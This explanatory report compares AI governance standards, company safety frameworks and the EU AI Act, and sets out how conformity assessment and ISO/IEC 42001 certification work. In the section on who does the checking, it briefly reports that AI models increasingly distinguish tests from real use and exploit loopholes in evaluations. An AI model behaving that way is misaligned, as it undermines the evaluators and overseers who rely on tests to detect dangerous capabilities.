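# Open AI governance standards, company safety frameworks and statutory risk regimes compared

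## Three kinds of rules for AI and how compliance is checked

AI governance means deciding what AI systems may do, who is responsible for them, and how outsiders can check whether the rules are followed. Much of it now rests on three kinds of rules. Standards bodies publish requirements that any organisation can adopt. Companies that build the most capable AI models publish their own safety frameworks. Legislatures pass laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, that sort AI systems by risk and require evidence of compliance before the riskier ones reach the market.

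All three kinds of rules can apply to one organisation at once. A bank that screens loan applicants with AI may hold a certificate under a standard, rent a model whose developer has a safety framework, and owe duties under the AI Act. The texts share words such as "risk", "assessment" and "audit", but Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in what they count as risk. Dhiman therefore objects to the conversion tables now common among practitioners, which match clauses of one text to articles of another as if the texts were near-substitutes, because no table can remove those differences. The paper is a single practitioner's preprint, and its scheme for unifying the texts has not been tested in the field, but the objection can be checked by reading the texts carefully, and it holds.

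### Standards, company frameworks and statutes

The three kinds of rules are easiest to tell apart by who wrote them, what they govern, who checks compliance, and what happens when someone doesn't comply.

*AI governance and standards* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce, defines a standard as a document that sets out requirements, guidelines or characteristics for a product, service, process or system. Committees write standards in voluntary bodies such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), where members must reach consensus, which takes time. The Chamber represents business and wants governments to rely more on standards, but it concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with AI development and that standards often grow out of developers' needs rather than regulators'.

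Open AI governance standards are voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, covers the policies, roles, procedures and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from NIST, the US standards agency, is similar, but it is guidance and has no certification.

A company safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Of the forms of non-binding rule that the Chamber lists, a safety framework most resembles a code of conduct, but a single developer writes it instead of a group. Competitors and customers have no committee in which to object to a weak clause, and the developer can rewrite the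 text.

A statute binds the firms it covers whether or not they agree to it. Most duties under the AI Act depend on an AI system's intended purpose and on whether a firm is the system's provider (its maker), deployer (its user), importer or distributor. The same model can therefore be part of both a lightly regulated product and a heavily regulated one.

| | Standard | Company safety framework | Statute |
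|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Committees at a standards body | The AI developer | A legislature |
| What it governs | Often an organisation and its procedures | The developer's own models | Mainly systems on the market or in use |
| Who checks | The firm, a customer or an independent certifier | Mostly the developer | The maker or a designated outside body, then public authorities |
| What follows from failure | No certificate, perhaps a lost contract | Whatever the developer promised; public criticism | Orders to correct or withdraw; penalties |

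The table gives typical cases, and its columns overlap. The AI Act has also covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the companies' risk practices into law.

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023. Developers began publishing safety frameworks the same year, and ISO and IEC published 42001 that December. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone uses and August 2028 for AI inside products that EU law already regulates.

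### Who does the checking

Most of the terms used for checking compliance are older than AI. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines its title term as any demonstration that an object, such as a product, process, person or organisation, meets stated requirements. The definition does not restrict who does the demonstrating, so it covers a manufacturer that tests its own kettles as well as a laboratory.

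What distinguishes the checkers is their relation to the object:

- In first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object, or is the object, does the checking.
- In second-party assessment, somebody with a user's interest does it, such as a purchaser auditing a supplier.
- In third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who carries out a company's internal audit on its behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. Regulators are among the examples of second parties, because they represent the people who use the product. When an AI developer pays a specialist firm to probe a new model for dangerous knowledge, the tests are first-party if the developer directs the work, even though news coverage may well call the result independent.

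Standards writers are supposed to write a text that a maker, a purchaser and an independent body can all use to check compliance. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) calls this the "neutrality principle". A claim that a firm "complies with" a standard therefore does not identify who checked, so it is worth asking.

Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as how hot a kettle's handle gets. Auditing means gathering information about the object being assessed and comparing it with requirements fixed beforehand. Model evaluation, a term from the AI field, is closest to testing. Evaluators give a model a set of tasks and record what it does. This produces behavioural evidence, which comes from observing the model rather than examining its internals.

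A score of this kind can be judged only against a stated limit. In a company safety framework, that limit is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

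After the testing or auditing, a reviewer decides whether the results show that the requirements are met and issues a statement. The statement is a declaration if the provider issues it about its own object, and a certification if an independent body issues it. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work, but does not certify any product itself. ISO does none of this. According to its web page *Conformity assessment*, a firm that wants a certificate has to go to an external certification body.

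Certificates can also become outdated, so certifiers repeat some of the checks at intervals, which the vocabulary calls surveillance. ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but does not, by itself, give any contractual or legal guarantee. Any legal effect has to come from a contract or a law.

### A toy sold in Europe

Toy safety law is an example of how a law does that. From 1 August 2030, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) will govern toys such as a wooden train set. Until then, the Toy Safety Directive of 2009 applies, and its chapter on *Conformity assessment* offers manufacturers the same two basic routes.

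Under the new regulation, the manufacturer first assesses safety hazards, including chemical, mechanical, electrical and fire hazards. It then checks its own production if it has applied harmonised standards that cover every relevant safety requirement and whose references have been published in the EU's Official Journal. Harmonised standards are European standards made at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The equivalent route under the directive, which the Commission calls self-verification, involves no outside body.

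The other route applies if no such standards exist, if the manufacturer applied them only in part, if a published restriction on a standard affects the toy, or if the manufacturer thinks the toy needs outside assessment. The toy then goes to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out assessments the law requires. The notified body examines the design as a "type", the manufacturer must keep production in line with it, and the certificate is reviewed at least every five years. Notified bodies must be accredited and independent of the manufacturer, and the pay of their top managers and assessors must not depend on the number or results of their assessments.

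The train set then carries the CE mark. On the self-verification route, no laboratory outside the company has to examine the toy, though a parent may assume the mark means one has approved it. Following the harmonised standards gives the manufacturer a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats the toy as meeting the safety requirements those standards cover unless somebody shows otherwise.

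National authorities can still try to show that a toy breaks the rules. If they find that it does, they must order the company to fix the problem, and if the company does not, they must restrict sales, withdraw the toy from the market or recall it. Member states set the penalties. When an authority reports such a case, it must also indicate whether the fault lay in the toy or in the standard, which is sensible because the system relies so heavily on standards.

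A teddy bear with a built-in chatbot falls under both the toy regulation and the AI Act, because the toy regulation leaves hazards that stem from the AI to the AI Act. The AI Act classes the AI as high-risk if it is a safety component and the toy requires third-party assessment. The AI remains high-risk even if the manufacturer avoids the notified body by applying harmonised standards. The risk class therefore doesn't determine who checks the product, although people often assume that "high-risk" means an outside body has checked it.

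### What changes when the software acts

The bear only talks, and a person decides what to do about its answer. Much thinking about software quality assumes this arrangement.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or other software with little or no human approval of each step. Its autonomy grows with the number of steps it takes between human approvals and with what it can access during them. The same model can be an assistant in one product and an agent in another. For example, an assistant might read a supplier's invoice and tell a clerk whether it is due, while an agent with access to the firm's bank account and email could pay the invoice, write to the supplier and update the ledger. Dhiman compares the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and sees a widening gap between all three and AI agents.

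Part of the trouble is that the agent's actions have effects outside the system. The clerk can ignore a wrong answer, but not a wrong payment that has already left the account. The harm from a mistake depends on the payment limit, whether the bank can reverse the transfer, and who else has acted on the email. A test of the model alone will miss these factors because they are not properties of the model.

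The agent also works with permissions that somebody delegated to it. Sometimes it uses the clerk's own login, so the ledger records that the clerk made the payment. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, it becomes hard to tell who authorised what. The AI Act's roles of provider and deployer still apply, but one company may have built the model, another the agent, and a third may have supplied the password. Working out which of them could have prevented the payment requires records that an ordinary login does not create.

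An agent may also take different steps when given the same instruction twice, because language models usually choose words partly at random and because the inbox it reads has changed since the last run. Suppose an agent pays the wrong account in one task out of a hundred. An evaluator who runs 100 independent test tasks has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no errors, yet at 5,000 invoices a month the firm should expect about 50 wrong payments. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs roughly 300 runs without an error, and the test invoices must resemble the real ones.

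Type examination works for toys because one train set is fairly representative of the next ten thousand. Giving an AI agent a new tool or wider permissions, however, can change what the assessor examined. Product law already covers some changes of this kind. Under the toy regulation, a business takes on the maker's duties if it physically or digitally alters a toy already on the market, in a way that the maker did not foresee and that affects safety, and then sells it. A legislator could treat a new permission for an agent in the same way. But few businesses rebuild toys, while an office can give its agent access to another system at any time, so a rule requiring a fresh assessment each time would be very hard to follow.

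## What makes a standard open and sector-neutral

Organisations that promote AI standards like to call them open, and the word covers four separate claims:

- Anyone may take part in drafting the standard.
- Anyone may read the text for free.
- Anyone may implement the standard without paying its owners or patent holders.
- Anyone can test whether something conforms, using public tools.

A text can be open in one sense and closed in the others. ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF, EN 18286 and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are four texts that matter for AI and illustrate this. EN 18286 is a European standard for the quality management systems that the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, it is the first harmonised standard for the Act whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal.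 MCP is a specification for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The AI developer Anthropic published it in November 2024 and handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation about a year later.

| | Open drafting | Free to read | Free to implement | Public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through a national standards body | No | Yes, after buying a copy | No |
| NIST AI RMF | Anyone could comment; NIST decided | Yes | Yes | No |
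| EN 18286 | Mainly through a national standards body | On sale; the public can ask the Commission for a copy | Yes, after obtaining a copy | No |
| MCP | Anyone can propose changes; maintainers decide | Yes | Yes | Partly |

None of the four standards is fully open, though MCP comes closest. EN 18286, the only one that carries a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, is among the least open.

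The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, so an engineer in Lyon who wants to change a clause has to join the French body and persuade it first. Drafting is much more open at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core protocols. It has no formal membership and works on mailing lists and at meetings that anyone may join (Mueller and Yoo, 2025, *Taking Standards Seriously*).

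The right to implement a standard without a fee matters most when the standard depends on patented technology. Makers of video equipment, for example, pay royalties on inventions that some ISO/IEC compression standards need. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 consist of management requirements, such as holding review meetings. A firm may pay for the text and for an auditor, but it owes no licence fee for meeting those requirements.

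Public tests work only where a computer can check the requirement. MCP's maintainers publish software that checks whether a program's messages follow the protocol. A pass shows that two programs can exchange messages, but not that an agent will use the connection sensibly. Software cannot establish whether a company's managers reviewed their AI risks properly, so people have to check compliance with the two management standards. The NIST framework has no pass-or-fail requirements to test.

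### Paying to read a text with legal effect

Charging for a standard becomes a legal problem when compliance with it creates a presumption of conformity. Someone who wants to show that a company broke the law despite following the standard has to know what the standard requires. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a case mostly about toy standards.

In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org in California and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on tests for nickel. The Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which claim copyright in the texts and sell them. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and annulled the refusal (Case C-588/21 P). It reasoned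 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that people need to be able to find out what the law is, so the public interest in disclosure outweighed the commercial harm.

Standards bodies have a serious argument for charging for their standards. Employers usually pay the experts on the committees, but sales cover part of the cost of the secretariat. If sales fall, the bodies may need more money from member companies, which could give those companies more influence. But a legislature that gives legal weight to a private text can also pay for it, just as it pays to publish its own laws.

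The judgment lets people request copies of harmonised standards from the Commission, but it did not abolish copyright, and obtaining a copy gives no general right to republish it. The reasoning should cover EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard for the Act, so the ruling does not stop ISO from selling it.

The question still affects ISO and IEC because many harmonised standards reproduce international ones. In December 2024 they sued the Commission in the General Court (Case T-631/24) over public access to harmonised standards that contain their material. The financial argument is stronger here, since a European right of access could reduce sales of a text that ISO sells worldwide. If they cannot protect those sales, ISO and IEC could refuse to let European bodies adopt their standards, and companies would then face two sets of requirements.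 EN 18286 is less exposed to this risk because the European bodies wrote it for the AI Act instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards

Anyone can request a finished standard, but by then the debate over its content has ended. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write AI standards, including those for the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) takes part, and its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that confidentiality rules apply to all ongoing projects. Readers who want details have to ask their national standards body.

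Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained on 16 July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on 26 September (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025).

The group argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, their drafting should be as open as lawmaking is required to be. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committees. The Commission already applies similar rules to its own expert groups.

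There is some evidence for the complaint about balance. Euronews (2025) reported the group's count of experts on national AI standards committees, in which people representing corporate interests made up 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. The count comes from a campaign group, covers only three countries (one of them outside the EU), and doesn't show whose wording ended up in the text. The European Commission (2025) replied that many more civil society groups than usual were taking part, including ETUC, the consumer group ANEC and the children's rights group 5Rights. That is a fair point about access, although a handful of groups may struggle to follow every draft.

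In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman's questions, the European Commission said that the standards bodies are private and that it may not interfere with the technical content of their work, but it also described several controls. It issues the request for the standards, and seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they can advise but not vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, and it can restrict or withdraw a citation if the European Parliament or a member state later objects to the standard.

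These controls all concern the text, while the complaint was largely about who wrote it. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one of JTC 21's working groups. The Commission replied that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing whom the experts worked for. So officials were monitoring the committee closely without a record of its members' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider, though it could have.

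In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to include more groups, but she was not satisfied on transparency. She pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards, leaving open whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked whether the Commission had any legal means of getting more openness from the standards bodies.

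On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) makes the Commission responsible for ensuring that the standards bodies act, which had been Corporate Europe Observatory's main point. She cannot force the Commission to comply, and because her request came after the Commission had cited EN 18286 in October, it can only improve the drafting of later standards.

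Publishing minutes might make experts speak less frankly, because their employers and competitors could read every concession, and the real bargaining might move to private calls. The Internet Engineering Task Force has worked largely in the open for decades, which is evidence that technical experts can reach consensus in public. But its participants mostly argue about how computers exchange data, and an argument about how much bias is acceptable in a recruitment tool would attract different people.

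### The case for private consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo, of the University of Pennsylvania's law school, know about the problems with committees but still argue that the most promising way to govern AI is through private consensus standards, by which they mean voluntary standards that companies, researchers, civil society and others develop together.

Their premise is that detailed rules for AI are inevitable. Developers need to know what to test, auditors need criteria to audit against, and courts need a way to decide who is at fault when a system causes harm. If standards bodies don't write the details, legislators, regulators or judges eventually will, so the choice is about who writes them.

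The next premise is that no institution that could write the rules is ideal. Democratic accountability takes time, detailed rules go out of date, and the people who know most about a technology often have a financial interest in it. Mueller and Yoo cite the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana fallacy", which is rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an imaginary one. A fair test compares actual standards bodies with actual governments.

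They then argue that standards do better in that comparison. Committees draw on people who work with the technology, and they can revise a text faster than a legislature can. Standards also cross borders more easily than laws. Perhaps most importantly, companies can choose between rival standards, so a bad one can fail without doing much damage, whereas a bad legal requirement binds everyone. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Participants can also leave a standards body that doesn't work. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium.

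Mueller and Yoo's final premise is that good procedures and government support can reduce the weaknesses of standards, such as industry capture and lack of binding force, at a lower cost than switching to regulation. They conclude that standards are the best of the imperfect options.

The weakest step in Mueller and Yoo's argument is the comparison between Wi-Fi and AI governance. People who bought Wi-Fi equipment could tell whether it was fast, and they were the ones who suffered if it wasn't. When a bank picks a lenient standard for its loan-screening software, much of the harm falls on applicants, who didn't choose the standard and may never learn about it. Competition between standards could then favour whichever is cheapest to follow. Mueller and Yoo recognise the danger of a race to the bottom, but the market can't be the main safeguard against it where the people at risk aren't the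 customers.

Their comparison also leaves out the arrangement the EU uses. They mostly contrast private standards with traditional regulation and cite the AI Act as an example of the latter, but the Act sets general requirements and relies on standards for much of the detail. This arrangement also weakens the competition they value, because only three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, can write harmonised standards. Dissatisfied experts could found a new body, but its standards wouldn't have the same legal effect.

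### Objections to rule by committee

Critics of private standards often object first to industry dominance. Mueller and Yoo concede that expertise and self-interest tend to come together, and they propose to manage the problem through better procedures. Companies lobby legislatures too, so a fair comparison can't assume that parliaments are free of industry influence. But legislators vote in public and voters can remove them, whereas an expert on JTC 21 may be a consultant whose clients nobody outside the committee can identify. Better procedures could fix much of this, and requiring experts to disclose their employers and clients would be an easy first step.

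Europe's record on speed is poor. The Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023 and did not cite one until October 2026. In that time the standards bodies also gave up part of the process that is supposed to justify their role. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* that CEN and CENELEC took the unprecedented step of suspending their usual consensus process and gave the delayed work to chosen experts. Specialists on the committees objected strongly, and critics said the move broke the bodies' own rules. Defenders can reply that legislation is also slow, since the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and that the standards were unusually hard to write because they had to match a new law. Both replies are reasonable, but they support only the claim that standards are no slower than laws,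 not the claim that they are faster.

The companies most likely to cause harm may be the least likely to adopt a voluntary standard, and the threat of losing a contract or a certificate works only if the customer cares about the harm. Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntariness protects everyone from bad requirements. That is true, but it also lets companies evade good ones. If the harm falls on third parties, a public authority has to decide when compliance becomes mandatory.

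The hardest objection is that standards shouldn't settle questions about rights. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that EU law should bar the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects 4% of creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group and 6% from another. An engineer can measure the gap and say how certain the measurement is, but whether the gap is acceptable is a question about discrimination, and expertise in statistics doesn't give anyone the authority to settle it.

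Mueller and Yoo reply that broad principles such as fairness give developers very little guidance, so somebody has to turn them into requirements. They think engineers and affected groups can use a well-run standards process to negotiate what fairness means in practice. The reply is an argument against keeping rights out of technical documents altogether, because a bank can't test its software against the word "fairness". It doesn't answer BEUC's point about who has the final say. A sensible division would leave the measurement method to the committee and the acceptable gap between groups to lawmakers, regulators and courts. The two decisions are hard to separate, though, because the committee's choice of what to measure can make a gap look larger or disappear.

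### What a sector-neutral text can and can't specify

Sector-neutral standards are written to apply in any industry, not just one such as medicine or finance. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are sector-neutral, and EN 18286 covers providers of high-risk AI across industries.

The main benefit of a sector-neutral standard is a shared vocabulary. If a hospital and an insurer buy software from the same supplier, both can ask for its AI risk assessment and expect a similar document. The supplier can run one set of procedures and reuse most of the evidence, which matters a lot to a small firm. Such a standard suits general-purpose models particularly well, because a developer can't list in advance every industry that will use its model.

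A sector-neutral standard leaves out the tolerance, meaning how much error a particular use can bear. A product standard for kettles can set a maximum temperature for the handle, but no single figure would work for AI in every sector. A limit of one error in a hundred might be needlessly strict for a company using AI to sort customer emails and far too lax for a hospital using it to calculate drug doses.

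Sector-neutral standards therefore tend to require a process in which the organisation identifies its risks, decides how much risk to accept, and keeps records of what it did. Two hospitals could follow this process properly and accept different error rates for the same task. There is a good argument for leaving that decision to each hospital, since it knows its patients and which errors its staff will catch. But this also lets an organisation choose a limit that its system already meets.

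Mueller and Yoo expect standards for testing AI to be specific to each application, because a self-driving car and a diagnostic tool need very different tests. Sector bodies can add such tests and limits to a general management standard while keeping most of the shared vocabulary. Until they do, an organisation can meet every clause of the general standard even though no one outside it has set a limit on how often its AI may be wrong.

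## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main AI standard of this type. A company can hire an independent certifier to audit it against the standard and, if it passes, advertise the certificate to reassure customers. The certificate covers the company's AI management system, not the AI itself, which customers can easily miss.

Northmoor, a fictional software company, sells two products. One is a tool that ranks job applicants for employers, and the other is an AI agent that answers customer emails for online shops and can issue refunds.

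### From planning to correction

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets out its requirements in clauses 4 to 10. The clause numbers match those of ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company can run the three systems together. The clauses follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. Clauses 4 to 7 mostly cover planning, clause 8 covers doing the work, clause 9 covers checking it and clause 10 covers correcting what went wrong.

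Under clause 4, Northmoor determines its role in relation to its AI systems. For example, it built the ranking tool but rents the language model behind the agent. It also identifies the people and organisations with an interest in the systems and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. Rejected applicants are an obvious group, though Northmoor has some freedom to choose which of their expectations to include. Northmoor then sets and documents the boundaries of the management system.

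Clause 5 makes top management responsible for setting an AI policy, providing resources and assigning roles. ISO/IEC define top management in relation to the scope of the system. If Northmoor's system covers only its recruitment division, the head of that division can fill the role and the chief executive need not be involved.

The most important clause is clause 6, which requires Northmoor to first write criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Northmoor then identifies its risks, estimates how serious the consequences would be for the company, individuals and society, judges how likely they are where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. Suppose it decides that the ranking tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants. A rate of 4% in tests would be acceptable, but at 7% Northmoor would have to choose a treatment, such as having a person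 review rejections, and the responsible managers would have to approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. Its method must also give consistent and comparable results when repeated, which makes it harder to change the test every year to get a better result. However, clause 6 doesn't require Northmoor to set a stricter limit, such as 2%.

Northmoor also needs a process for assessing the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and societies, including the impact of foreseeable misuse. This assessment overlaps with the risk assessment but focuses on the people affected. A company's risk assessment might rate a wrongly rejected applicant as a small problem, because applicants aren't its customers and rarely sue, but an impact assessment has to consider what the rejection means for the applicant. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on impact assessments.

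Clause 7 covers staff competence, communication and documents. Under clause 8, Northmoor carries out the assessments and treatments it planned and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. Northmoor largely decides for itself whether giving the refund agent access to another system is a significant change. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the company to fix failures and address their causes.

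### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are measures for changing a risk. *ISO 42001 Controls*, a guide from the compliance vendor Konfirmity, gives their nine groups: AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency, use, and relations with third parties.

A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls it needs to treat its risks, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it hasn't left out anything necessary. It can also add controls of its own. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, which justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The company can justify an exclusion by arguing that its risk assessment showed no need for the control.

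This flexibility makes sense, since a law firm that uses a chatbot and a company that trains its own models need different controls. But two companies can hold the same certificate and have quite different safeguards. A customer would see the difference in the statement of applicability. The standard requires the company to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a customer who wants the details should ask for them in the contract.

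### How a company gets the certificate

The applicant sets the scope of its own management system, and the certifier audits what is within that scope. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an article by a manager at the certifier Schellman, describes two audit stages. In Stage 1, which usually takes one or two days, the auditors check whether the policies and documents are ready. In Stage 2, which typically takes one to three weeks depending on the scope, they interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that the company does what its documents describe. The company must deal with any failures they find before the certifier issues the certificate.

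The certificate is valid for three years. In the second and third years the company has a shorter surveillance audit, which focuses on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. If the company wants to renew, it goes through a full audit.

Some certifiers issued one-year certificates within the three-year certification cycle, partly to make sure clients paid for the next audit. In March 2026 European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, rejected the practice and held that the certificate must clearly show the three-year cycle.

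Not every certifier is accredited. Sigman explains that accreditation bodies watch the certifier carry out an audit, review its procedures and the competence of its teams, and repeat the process every year. He recalls that one organisation claimed to hold the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard had come out. Sigman benefits from the distinction because he works for an accredited certifier, but the distinction is real, and a customer should check for accreditation first.

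### What certifiers have to do under ISO/IEC 42006

Until July 2025, there was no international standard specific to auditing AI management systems, so certifiers relied on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, added further rules to that standard. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) shows how India's accreditation board checks certifiers against those rules, clause by clause.

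Some of the rules protect the certifier's independence. It may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It also may not outsource the certification work.

Other requirements concern the auditors' competence. Each auditor needs university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of AI-related experience, and 24 hours of relevant training. Together, the team must understand the technology in the client's systems and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits will do instead. One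 year of AI experience is probably enough to check whether a company followed its testing procedure, but not to judge whether the test was any good, so that judgement depends heavily on the technical experts the certifier brings along.

In the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, audit time depends on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with adjustments for other factors. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, explains that part-time AI work counts towards a full-time equivalent. A company's headcount is a reasonable guide to how many people an auditor has to interview, but a poor guide to how dangerous its AI is, because a company with 30 staff can deploy an agent that moves more money than the systems of a company with 3,000.

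A client may also keep sensitive material, such as source code or raw data, from the auditors. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without the material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. The certificate must name the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products, processes or services.

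### One product inside the scope and one outside

Suppose Northmoor defines its certification scope as "the development and support of applicant-ranking software" and passes. Its home page now says "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", which reassures an online shop that wants to buy the refund agent. The claim is true, but the certifier never looked at the agent. The team behind it may have no risk criteria, no record of who approved its refund limit, and no plan for when it pays the wrong person.

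An employer buying the ranking tool is in a better position, because the auditors checked that Northmoor had set its 5% limit, run its tests, recorded the result and got management's approval. They did not repeat the tests or decide whether rejecting one in twenty qualified applicants is acceptable.

Auditors also work from samples. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from another compliance vendor, describes a common gap in which companies have an approval step for new releases on paper but haven't built it into their software tools. Suppose Northmoor released 40 updates in a year and skipped approval for four of them. An auditor who picks five of the 40 records at random has a 57% chance of seeing none of the four. Reading 15 records would reduce that chance to 14%, but the client would have to pay for the extra time.

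If the certificate is accredited and in date, and the product is in scope, a customer may infer that:

- the supplier has an AI policy, named people responsible for it, written risk criteria and a process for impact assessment;
- outside auditors found enough evidence that staff follow these procedures, and they come back every year;
- the supplier compared its controls with Annex A and can explain the ones it left out;
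- somebody has to investigate when a failure comes to light and correct its cause.

A customer may not infer that:

- the product is accurate, fair or safe, because the certifier didn't test it;
- the supplier's other products come under the same procedures;
- two certified suppliers use the same controls or accept the same error rate;
- the product complies with the law.

Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as a practical way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organisation, rather than to examine the details of specific applications.

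Recruitment software like Northmoor's is high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In March 2026 the European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001. Adoption alone doesn't give a standard a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission must also cite it in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the Act.

Even when an agent is within a certificate's scope, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the agent's software enforces company policy. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviewed 24 sources on agents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's documents. It found that governance standards set out obligations without specifying where in a running system an approval limit applies, how to block an unsafe action, or what evidence to keep for a later dispute. The review was selective and included no new experiments, but the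 clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 support this finding. Northmoor could have an exemplary refund policy and an agent whose software doesn't enforce it. A good auditor might notice, but the standard doesn't specify exactly where to look.

Amazon Web Services announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 that covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, the workplace assistant Amazon Q Business, and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. It did not cover Amazon Rekognition, the company's image and face analysis service. Amazon may have widened the scope since, so a customer would need to check the current certificate. Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025 and described it as covering the company's AI management system. That description doesn't identify the products covered, so a customer would need the scope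 statement. Both companies were certified before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

### The free alternative from NIST

NIST's AI RMF covers many of the same topics but doesn't require an auditor. It has four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets up policies, roles and a culture in which people raise problems. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for, who uses it and whom it could harm. It tests and tracks the risks under Measure, and decides what to do about them under Manage. NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, privacy and fairness.

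In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. According to Dhiman, the profile identifies 12 areas of risk that generative AI creates or worsens and proposes more than 200 actions, each linked to one of the four functions. A small company deciding what to do about a chatbot will probably get more practical help from this free document than from the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

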